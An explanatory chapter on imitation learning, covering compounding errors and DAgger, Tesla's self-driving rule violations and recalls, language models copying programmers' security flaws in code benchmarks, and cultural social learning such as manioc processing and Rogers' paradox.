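Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm unfamiliar situations can do. Suppose a journey has $T$ steps, and each step on which the program does the wrong thing counts as one mistake. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the program departs from the expert's choice at step $t$, measured in the situations the expert gets into, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the journey.

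Until its first mistake, the program is in the same situations as the expert would be. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case it never recovers and gets every remaining step wrong, which makes $T-t+1$ mistakes including the first. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

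A longer journey has both more chances for a first mistake and more time after that mistake for things to go wrong.

If a journey has 100 steps and the average error is 1%, there can be at most 100 mistakes, or one at every step. The actual number depends on what happens after a mistake.

| What happens after a mistake | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The program recovers at once | 1 |
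| The program stays wrong until a second slip cancels the first | about 29 |
| The program never recovers, and slips are equally likely at every step | about 37 |
| The program never recovers, and always slips at the first step | 100 |

The second row uses a formula by Matti Kääriäinen, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites to show that quadratic growth can happen. The last row still has an average error of 1%, because the program is wrong in one of every 100 situations the expert encounters.

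When errors are rare and the program never recovers from one, doubling the length of a journey roughly quadruples the expected number of mistakes. At an error rate of 0.01% per step, a journey of 100 steps has about 0.5 expected mistakes and one of 200 steps has about 2.

### The DAgger remedy

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the missing examples by letting the program get into trouble during training:

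1. An expert drives, and the program learns from the records by ordinary behavioural cloning.
2. The program drives, and the researchers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The researchers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train the program again.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that performs best in testing.

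The expected number of mistakes is then roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the program gets into, and $u$ is the most mistakes that one wrong action could add if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, $u$ is 1, and 100 steps with a 1% error rate lead to about one mistake. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't recover either, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

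The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With plain behavioural cloning, more laps by the human expert did not help, because the laps were much alike. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck right next to obstacles, where the expert had never been, but DAgger's Mario learned to get out.

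Using DAgger on a real road means letting an unfinished program make mistakes. The 2026 traffic survey describes two ways to reduce the danger. HG-DAgger prompts the human to take control only in situations the method predicts to be risky. DART disturbs the expert's driving during recording, so the records include the expert's recoveries.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

For over a decade, the quadratic result was a standard argument against plain behavioural cloning. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the problem is often less serious. Training that maximises the sum of log probabilities also maximises the probability of the complete recorded journeys. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the probability $p$ that the copy departs from the expert anywhere on a journey depends on the number of recorded journeys and the range of policies under consideration,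 and need not grow with the length of the journey. The expected number of mistakes on a journey of length $T$ is then at most $pT$, which grows only in proportion to the length.

This result also requires that the family of policies include the expert's own, and that the program use the same policy throughout the journey, so that what it learns at one step helps at the others. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert for corrections has no general advantage. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert.

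Real driving can break every one of these conditions except the shared policy. Human drivers are inconsistent, and Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary their choices, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The program may also be unable to represent the driver's policy, for instance because the driver checks a mirror that the camera doesn't cover. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that, in that case, methods that score predictions one step at a time can do worse than the best available policy by a factor that grows with the number of steps. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this limitation is a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

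Steering adds another difficulty because it is continuous. A program can match a person's chess move exactly, but its steering angle will always be off by a fraction of a degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. On a test system they designed to be hard, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

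Simchowitz and colleagues also found that programs that commit to several actions at a time did better in their experiments, and that plain behavioural cloning works if the expert's records cover a wide enough range of situations. Pomerleau's shifted images artificially provided some of that range. Corrections from an expert remain useful too. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that when the expert's feedback is noisy, learning from fixed records can get exponentially worse as the task gets longer, while learning from corrections avoids this.

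### Bad copies and copies of bad habits

These results are about programs that fail to drive like the expert. A program can also copy a driver accurately and break the law because the driver does. DAgger does not help with that because its corrections come from the expert, and an expert who rolls through stop signs will also give rolling as the right action.

The two problems differ in whether more accurate copying would help. A more accurate copy of a good driver would drift off the road less often, but a more accurate copy of someone who rolls through stop signs would roll through more of them. Language models have the second problem when they write code with the security flaws that programmers commonly introduce.

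To remove a copied habit, the designer needs another source of information about what good driving is. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one part of a driving system to imitate people and another to earn rewards, and reports that the combination could correct poor choices by the human experts. Someone then has to decide what to reward and whether to penalise a rolling stop on an empty road.

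### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla's engineers once answered that question in favour of rolling. On October 20, 2020, the company released a version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, that could pass through some junctions without a complete stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions:

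- The owner had switched the feature on in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph, or about 9 km/h.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had a clear enough view as it approached.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

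If any of these conditions failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met NHTSA officials on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on January 20 to recall 53,822 cars. It disabled the feature with an over-the-air software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature, but failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash (NHTSA, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign*, 2022).

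Tesla designed the rolling stop as a feature, and it matched what drivers commonly do. Nothing in Tesla's filing shows that the software learned it by imitating drivers. The recall is therefore evidence that regulators may reject a common human habit in a machine, not an example of behavioural cloning going wrong.

It also shows a limit of serving individuals. A car rolled only if its owner had switched the feature on. The owner saves a few seconds, but part of the risk falls on other people at the junction, who had no say in the setting. A perfect model of what the owner wants would leave those people out unless the designer also gave their interests some weight.

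### Training on human driving

Tesla later relied much more on learning from examples. InsideEVs reported from Elon Musk's August 2023 demonstration that version 11 of FSD contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, and that version 12 had replaced almost all of it. Teslarati, citing Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, reported that the new neural network needed more than a million video clips before it began to perform well.

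During the demonstration, the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said, based on data Tesla had analysed, that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

Notebookcheck instead reported the 0.5% figure as the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. That is a much weaker claim, since the 0.5% would exclude a driver who stops properly nine times out of ten.

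If the figure means that people stop completely one time in 200, a program that copied them accurately would do the same. At ten stop signs a day, it would make a full stop about once every 20 days. A program that always chose the most common action would never make one. To train a car that obeys the law, a company using such data has to change whose driving the car learns from, for example by including more clips of the few drivers who stop, or add some other training signal.

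Musk's remark is the best evidence here that the system learned a bad habit by imitating drivers, because it suggests that the system would not have stopped reliably without the special training. The evidence is still indirect, and neither report explains why the car rolled on that occasion.

### The investigations of 2025 and 2026

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The most common complaints were about cars running red lights or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic.

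NHTSA wrote that it had identified incidents in which FSD's commands led cars to break traffic laws, and six crash reports described Teslas that ran red lights and hit other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem. Many of the other reports were drivers' complaints that the agency still had to assess, and opening an evaluation does not mean it has found a defect in the cars.

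By December 3, 2025, complaints had reached 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to explain the causes, including how the software detects signals and what happens when its map conflicts with its cameras. Neither document attributes the violations to imitation of human drivers.

The type of violation casts some doubt on that explanation. Some of the cars apparently stopped at a red light, then entered the junction while the light was still red. Few people do that, and few turn into oncoming traffic, so a faithful copy of ordinary drivers should rarely do either. A failure to recognise the signal or the lane would better explain both, though NHTSA had not established the cause.

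Imitation would better explain speeding near schools, because many people do it. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. The agency opened a review on October 9. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes. The agency had not decided whether to grant the petition when Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) appeared on October 13.

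Even if the allegation is true, the cars may not have learned to speed from people. The software could have missed a sign, or failed to detect that the school's lower limit was in force at that hour. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know what limit the software had registered. If it had the right limit and the cars exceeded it anyway, investigators could then check whether drivers in the training data did the same.

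### Keeping up with traffic

A serious argument for letting a self-driving car break some rules is that other drivers expect it to behave roughly as people do. If it keeps to the speed limit while everyone around it goes faster, they have to brake or overtake, and if it stops completely where most people roll through, it may surprise the driver behind.

The best-known evidence for this is David Solomon's 1964 study of crashes on main rural highways for the US Bureau of Public Roads. Solomon found that drivers travelling near the average speed had the lowest crash rates, and that rates were higher for both much slower and much faster drivers. Cars moving at the same speed do not need to overtake each other, which may explain part of the pattern.

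Later research supports Solomon's finding that driving faster than others is dangerous, but the evidence that driving somewhat slower is dangerous is much weaker. Craig Kloeden and colleagues, who studied crashes in Adelaide in the 1990s, found that the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above a limit of 60 km/h, but found no clear increase in risk for cars travelling below the limit. Some of Solomon's slow vehicles may have been slowing down to turn, which is risky for other reasons.

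The argument for matching other drivers is most plausible on a busy motorway, where a large difference in speed affects many of them. It barely supports Tesla's rolling stop, which worked only when the car detected no relevant moving traffic near the junction, so there was hardly anyone whose expectations it had to meet. Near a school, the people most at risk are children on foot, who gain nothing from a car matching the speed of other cars.

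### Whether typical driving is the right standard

Waymo's driverless taxis suggest that a machine can drive much more safely than people. The company's own analyses found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. A car that merely matched the human rate would therefore injure many more people than Waymo's cars do.

This makes the average human crash rate a poor target, but it does not rule out learning from people, because the comparison measures how often cars crash, not how their software learned to drive. An imitator could also be safer than the people it learned from, for the same reason that weak versions of Maia seem to beat weak players. People who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone cause crashes by doing things that most drivers in the same situation don't do. A program that always takes the most common action would leave out many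 of those rare errors but keep the ones that most people make, such as rolling through a stop sign.

A low crash rate over millions of miles can hide a problem that arises only in a particular situation. Claims Journal also reported that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board had both opened investigations into incidents in which Waymo's cars failed to slow or stop fully for school buses. Regulators therefore have reason to check whether cars follow specific rules, as well as how often they crash.

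A car still needs a good model of ordinary drivers, just as Diplodocus needed a model of ordinary Diplomacy players. It has to predict that the driver behind may expect it to roll through a stop sign. It can then brake earlier and more gently, and still stop.

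## Programming: copying the mistakes programmers commonly make

Copied mistakes are much easier to study in program code than in driving, where outsiders can rarely tell whether a self-driving car learned a bad habit from human drivers. Much of the code that language models learn from is public, security experts keep a catalogue of common weaknesses, and researchers can test a finished program for these weaknesses by attacking it.

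### Why a common flaw becomes a likely output

A language model first learns to write code by behavioural cloning, imitating everyone whose code is in its training data. The situation is the program so far, and the action is the next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol).

A model trained to predict public code reproduces programmers' habits according to how common they are. If most public programs protect passwords with an outdated method, the model will usually suggest that method, unless something else in the file points to a better one. Training penalises the model for failing to predict the outdated method where programmers used it, but not for the break-ins that method makes possible.

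*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) adds that good practice changes while old code stays online. Copilot, the coding assistant GitHub released in June 2021, often suggested ways of protecting passwords that experts had already abandoned. The paper attributes this to unmaintained code in Copilot's training data.

### Copilot in 2021 and 2022

Pearce's team wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious continuation could introduce a known weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each and obtained 1,689 valid programs. Using a scanning tool or reading the code themselves, they checked each program only for the weakness that its unfinished version was designed to test. About 40% of the programs had that weakness.

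The researchers deliberately chose situations where it is easy to write insecure code, so the 40% figure can't be applied to Copilot's code in general. They also didn't check whether the programs worked or how often people would make the same mistakes.

Imitation is particularly clear in one part of the study, where the researchers took a single database task and changed small details in the surrounding file.

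| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Added a secure database function | 0 of 18 |
| Added an insecure database function | 17 of 18 |
| Added a comment asking for secure code | 10 of 25 |
| Misspelled words throughout | 13 of 23 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the jump to 17 out of 18 is far too large. A good imitator should produce such a jump, since a programmer who has written one insecure function is likely to write another. Maia predicts weaker moves for weaker players for the same reason. Copilot adapted to the individual programmer and so repeated more of that programmer's own mistakes. Learning from one person instead of many does not remove bad habits if the system still learns to copy what that person does.

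In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested Copilot on 153 flaws that developers had introduced into real C and C++ projects and later fixed. For each one, they deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue. Copilot reproduced the original flaw in 51 cases (33.3%), reproduced the human fix in 39 (25.5%), and wrote something else in the other 63 (41.2%).

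Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, who had got all 153 cases wrong. But the study included only cases with a human error. A second programmer given the same files would probably have avoided some of the flaws too, so the study can't show that Copilot was better than people. When Copilot's code matched one of the two human versions, it matched the flawed one 57% of the time. The other 63 outputs matched neither version, and no one knows how many of them were secure.

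### Working code and secure code in 2026

Later studies test separately whether a program works and whether it is secure. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of seven model families, the latest released in August 2026. They gave 32 models the 119 tasks in the CWEval benchmark 100 times each, producing 380,800 programs. Each task asks for a single function and doesn't mention security.

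The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that work but are insecure. Among the families' newest top models, it ranged from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's code worked 94% of the time but was both working and secure only about 66% of the time. OpenAI's gap had been 30 points with GPT-4o in 2024. In every family, the newest top model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the first one did, but no family closed the gap.

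*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap when it tested six coding agents, which are systems that can write, run and revise code by themselves. The researchers made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described only what the software should do. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result.

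The two studies differ partly because of their choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues built every task around a real flaw that programmers had made, and favoured difficult ones. Neither study measures how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 public files whose authors credited an AI tool, and identified no weakness from the standard catalogue in 87.9% of them. That figure may make the tools look safer than they are, since 39% of the files were documentation.

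### How much of this is imitation

Wu's team found the most direct evidence of copying when they audited 120 failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw, and Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more often than any other model. The agents also wrote secure code at least as often when they rebuilt part of a project as when they filled in a function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap prompts the agent to recreate the original code, which fits what Pearce's team saw in 2021.

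Santos de Moura and colleagues found that almost every model still had two weaknesses in nearly all its working programs. Both come from failing to clean up user-supplied text before passing it on. Models that companies trained independently could easily share these weaknesses if they learned from similar public code, though the study did not trace the cause.

However, imitation doesn't explain every mistake. In one task, the newest models from three families introduced a weakness that their predecessors had avoided, because they used a more general search method than the task needed. In the audit, Moonshot's Kimi K3 tended to leave out any protection that the instructions didn't mention, which need not come from copying anyone.

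The tools available to programmers also make a large difference. One weakness in how programs check digital signatures appeared in 73% of working Go programs but only 4% of working Python programs. The Python library won't run unless the programmer states which method to accept. People who use the library have to do this too, so the public code that models learn from presumably contains fewer bad examples.

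Agents did worst when security depended on something nobody had told them. In Wu's study, 34% of attempts both worked and were secure when the danger was a memory error, which a careful programmer can prevent with a check in the code. The figure was 0.7% when the program had to withhold certain information. Someone who asks for a customer database presumably doesn't want strangers to read it, but may not specify who can see what. More examples of other people's code can't show who should have access at a particular business, so the system has to infer what this user wants or ask.

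### Training on tests

Companies no longer rely on imitation alone. They also train models on human ratings, which a later section covers, and on whether the models' code passes tests. This training discourages common mistakes that make a program fail.

A model rewarded for passing tests gets no reason from that reward to avoid a security flaw if the program still passes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the current focus on passing tests may be one cause of the gap they found. If so, the reward made models better at passing tests but left many of the insecure habits they had learned from programmers. Security improved from the first to the newest version of every model family that Santos de Moura's team studied. Later training may have helped, but the team couldn't separate its effect from that of larger models or better data.

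Tests can also cover security. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, built a system that looks up weaknesses relevant to a task and writes one test for function and one for security before it writes any code. It then repairs the program, keeping a repair only if it improves one test result without worsening the other. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, 92.1% of the system's programs on CWEval worked and were secure.

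### Asking for secure code

A user can also ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues tested this by repeating all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that told the agent to make the code secure.

| Model | Working | Working, with reminder | Working and secure | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
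| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the sentence added 16 to 22 percentage points with almost no loss of working code. A similar request had not helped Copilot in 2021. These models can therefore write considerably more secure code than they do by default, which puts users who don't know to ask at a disadvantage. Even with the reminder, every model failed more than half of the tasks.

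Asking for secure code can also make programs less likely to work. Al Mamun and Uddin tested a security instruction on 48 tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 5.5. The share of secure programs rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share of working programs fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. Security had less room to improve than in Wu's tasks because most of the programs were already secure without the instruction.

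### Whether people do any better

People wrote the flawed code that models learn from, so a fair test would compare models with programmers on the same work. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that security studies of AI code usually lack this comparison. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large study that included it, found that AI code was simpler and more repetitive but had more high-severity vulnerabilities.

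*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that humans introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample of real projects. Whether this means AI code is safer depends on how much of the code humans wrote. If they wrote 95% of it and introduced about 75% of the vulnerabilities, AI code would have more vulnerabilities per line.

Even if people and models made equally many mistakes, a model's mistakes could be repeated across more projects. Programmers have different gaps in their knowledge, but one model may write code for a very large number of projects, and a gap in its knowledge can put the same weakness in all of them. An attacker who learns to exploit that weakness once can use it many times. Using different models offers some protection, because a second model could catch some of the first one's errors. At least one of Wu's six agents produced working and secure code for 44% of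 the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent, but all six failed on the remaining 56%.

Human reviewers can catch errors too, but only if they look for them. Wu and colleagues note that people who leave the programming to an agent usually check whether the result works and rarely read the code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

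### Popular languages and libraries

Population models can also spread habits that are harmless in themselves. Programmers can often choose among several libraries, or packages of ready-made code, for the same job. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, the reference solution did not use it. The models were told to use an external library, which may have encouraged this, but rewording the instructions gave similar results.

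The researchers also asked the models to write initial code for five kinds of project for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety. When the researchers asked which language would be best, a model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A model can evidently give good advice about which language to use and still write the code in the common one.

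The preference for Python seems stronger than copying alone would produce. Twist and colleagues note that Python has not historically dominated GitHub to this extent, and suspect that companies include extra Python in the training data or favour it in later training. The way models choose tokens can also exaggerate a majority. Before choosing a token at random, a model usually raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one of two options has a probability of 70%, a temperature of 0.6 raises it to 80%. In the study's new projects, models with default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7 varied their libraries less than those with a default of 1.

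Popular tools are usually well maintained, and more people can read code that uses them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models also write more reliable code with popular frameworks, which gives developers another reason to choose them. A newer and better tool may then struggle to attract users, and the problem grows if models later learn from the code developers write with the popular ones.

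The models that Twist's team tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and coding agents seem to use a wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found 3,988 different external libraries in 26,760 changes that agents proposed to existing projects. But only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to a project, so people had probably already chosen most of the libraries. A model's preferences matter most in new projects, and according to research cited in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), they shift from one model version to the next. An update could therefore change which library many new projects start with.

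## Social learning in human cultures: when copying others pays

People gain a great deal of useful knowledge by copying others without fully understanding what they copy. Programmers often do this with code, and sometimes they copy a security flaw with it. Researchers who study cultural evolution, the spread and change of practices over generations, think that copying without understanding helps explain how humans came to live almost everywhere on Earth. They call learning from others social learning and learning by one's own trial individual learning, and they have used simulations and experiments to work out when social learning is beneficial.

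### Manioc

The best-known example comes from Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard University. It concerns manioc, also called cassava, a root that is a staple food for more than 500 million people. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. A badly prepared meal can make people violently ill at once, and smaller doses harm them slowly. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* links a monotonous diet of bitter cassava in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to konzo, a disease that suddenly paralyses the legs. In regions where konzo is common, even children without it show impaired mental development.

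People in the Amazon have eaten bitter manioc for thousands of years without such symptoms. They scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then let them stand for two days before eating them, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their day on this work, Henrich writes in a passage quoted in *Cassavas*.

Henrich asks what would happen if a Tukanoan mother dropped the steps that seemed unnecessary. She would save a lot of time and see no harm, because the boiled root no longer tastes bitter and makes nobody ill that day. Her family might develop symptoms years later, but it would be hard to connect them with the change. She can't learn the value of these steps by skipping them, so she is better off doing what everyone else does. Henrich calls such a procedure "causally opaque", Nautilus reports, because a learner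 can't easily work out what each step is for. On this account, the procedure could develop without anyone understanding it, because families whose habits happened to remove more of the poison did better and others copied them.

Mercier (2019), in the Cognition and Culture blog post *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggests a simpler explanation, that manioc prepared this way may just taste better. Mercier accepts that one person would struggle to invent the early steps, but their benefits are obvious, since they make the root less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. Only the last stage, which removes a small remaining amount of cyanide, might require faith in tradition, and even that isn't needed if people like the result.

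Taste can guide people part of the way. *Bitter taste receptors* describes bitterness as an important gauge of food safety, with cassava as the model example. Taste is less help in finding the right order of steps. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a European risk assessment, boiling fresh roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide, probably because heat disables the enzymes that would break the compounds down. Boiling first would therefore be an easy mistake to make. A blind tasting could help show whether people can taste the difference that the final two days make.

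Besides manioc, Henrich cites taboos in Fiji that forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain reef fish. The women could not explain the taboos, but Henrich and his wife Natalie found that they covered the species most likely to carry a toxin that can harm fetuses and infants. *Cultural evolution* (2021) reports that research on the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, suggests that hunters can inherit sophisticated bows without fully understanding how they work.

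In the canteen, the machine that inferred Ana's goals served her best, but if Henrich is right, copying works better with manioc. Suppose a kitchen robot watches a Tukanoan cook and concludes that she wants food that isn't bitter. It might skip leaving the manioc to stand for two days and slowly poison her family. A robot that cloned her behaviour would keep them safe. Inferring her goals isn't enough here, because neither she nor the robot knows why the two days matter. If Mercier is right, the problem is smaller, because the robot could learn that she likes manioc that has stood for two days.

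### Rogers' paradox

In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that a population whose members can easily copy one another does not necessarily do better than one in which everyone has to learn alone.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated Rogers' argument with 1,000 agents. At any time, one behaviour is right for the world. Each round has a 1% chance that the world changes and a different behaviour becomes right. Agents with the right behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving the round, and the others have an 85% chance. New agents replace the dead and inherit their way of learning from the survivors.

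Suppose first that everyone learns individually. An attempt succeeds 66% of the time, and the cost of learning takes off a twentieth of that:

$$0.95 \times 0.66 = 0.627, \qquad 0.627 \times 0.93 \approx 0.58.$$

The second number combines the chance of finding the right behaviour with the chance of surviving the round. Collins and colleagues use it to measure how well the population understands its world.

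Now suppose some agents copy instead. A copier picks another agent at random, gives up nothing to learn, and adopts that agent's behaviour. This works if the other agent was right and the world hasn't changed since. Copying has a slight advantage at first, because agents with the wrong behaviour die more often. If everyone else learns individually, about 65% of the survivors of a round have the right behaviour, so someone who copies a survivor succeeds about 64% of the time, compared with 62.7% for individual learning.

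Copiers therefore spread, but when the world changes and every old behaviour becomes wrong, only individual learners can discover the new one. Leaving deaths aside, suppose one agent in ten learns individually. About 6% of agents have the new behaviour in the first round after the change, and about 12% in the second. The population takes seven rounds to reach half of the 62.7% that individual learners reach in one round.

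The more copiers there are, the longer they stay wrong after each change. The share of copiers grows until copying does no better, on average, than individual learning. Individual learners still score 0.58, because their chances don't depend on what anyone else does. Copiers now score 0.58 too, so the population average is 0.58, the same as before anyone could copy.

Each person who starts copying others gains a little but leaves slightly less fresh information for everyone to copy. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and it explains why copying can make sense for each person without helping the group.

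*Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* recounts Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's reply to Rogers. They argued that his result is not a paradox if copying only saves the effort of learning, but that copying can raise average fitness and benefit everyone if it also gives learners better information than they could get alone.

One way to achieve this is to copy first, check whether the copied behaviour works, and learn individually if it doesn't. Magnus Enquist and colleagues call this critical social learning. If $p_s$ is the chance that copying succeeds and $p_i$ the chance that individual learning succeeds, the chance that at least one of them does is

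$$p = 1 - (1 - p_s)(1 - p_i).$$

If copying succeeds 60% of the time, this gives $1 - 0.4 \times 0.373$, or about 0.85. After multiplying by the survival rate, the score is 0.79 instead of 0.58. The calculation assumes that checking carries no penalty and always gives the right answer. This is nearly true for a tool that either cuts or doesn't, but checking manioc that hasn't stood for two days takes years.

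### The social learning tournament

Rogers compared only two simple ways of learning. To test many more, Rendell and colleagues (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010) ran a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize for the best strategy and received 104 entries.

Each simulated world had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours paid little, a few paid a lot, and the payoffs changed at random over time. In every round, an agent could make one of three moves:

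- *Innovate* taught it a random behaviour that it didn't yet know, with the exact payoff.
- *Observe* showed it what one or more other agents were doing at that moment, sometimes with errors in the behaviour or the payoff.
- *Exploit* performed a behaviour it already knew and earned the payoff.

Agents earned only by playing Exploit, so they earned nothing in rounds they spent learning. Agents died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements, which usually inherited their parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population towards the end of a simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under a wide range of conditions.

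The winner was *discountmachine*, which Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap had entered. When it learned, it almost always used Observe. It also gave less weight to old information. Its estimate of what a known behaviour would pay now was

$$w_{\text{expected}} = w\,(1-p)^i + \bar{w}\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^i\bigr),$$

where $w$ is the payoff the agent remembers, $i$ is the number of rounds since it got that information, $p$ is its estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in any one round, and $\bar{w}$ is its estimate of the average payoff. The factor $(1-p)^i$ is the chance that nothing has changed since. Suppose an agent saw a behaviour pay 10 five rounds ago and the average payoff is 2. If payoffs change 1% of the time, the behaviour is still worth about 9.6. If they change 10% of the time, it is worth about 6.7, and it may be time to look again.

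The organisers had not expected copying to do so well. Innovate took no longer than Observe and had no errors, while agents learned nothing new from more than half of all Observe moves in the first stage, mostly because they saw something they already knew. Yet when the researchers changed *discountmachine* so that it could only innovate, it came last among the finalists. When the two versions competed directly, the innovating one established itself only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing in every round.

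Copying did well because an agent that knows several behaviours performs the one with the highest payoff, so anyone who watches it sees a selection of good behaviours. If payoffs follow the exponential distribution used in the tournament, and a random behaviour has an average payoff of 1, the better of two averages 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. A copier benefits from this selection without seeing the payoffs, and strategies that relied on copying did well even when observation revealed nothing about payoffs. When Rendell and colleagues removed the selection, copying performed poorly. The same kind of selection is why a common human habit can reflect knowledge that a machine's designer lacks.

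The tournament also supports Rogers' warning. Strategies that did well against others tended to produce low average earnings when everyone used them. The best copiers relied partly on other agents' discoveries. In a population of only copiers, new behaviours could arise only through copying errors, and without those errors the copiers could not keep their earnings high. Still, timing mattered. The finalists learned mostly when payoffs had just dropped, a sign that the world had changed. In populations of these strategies, more copying went with slightly higher average earnings, whereas among poor strategies it went with much lower earnings.

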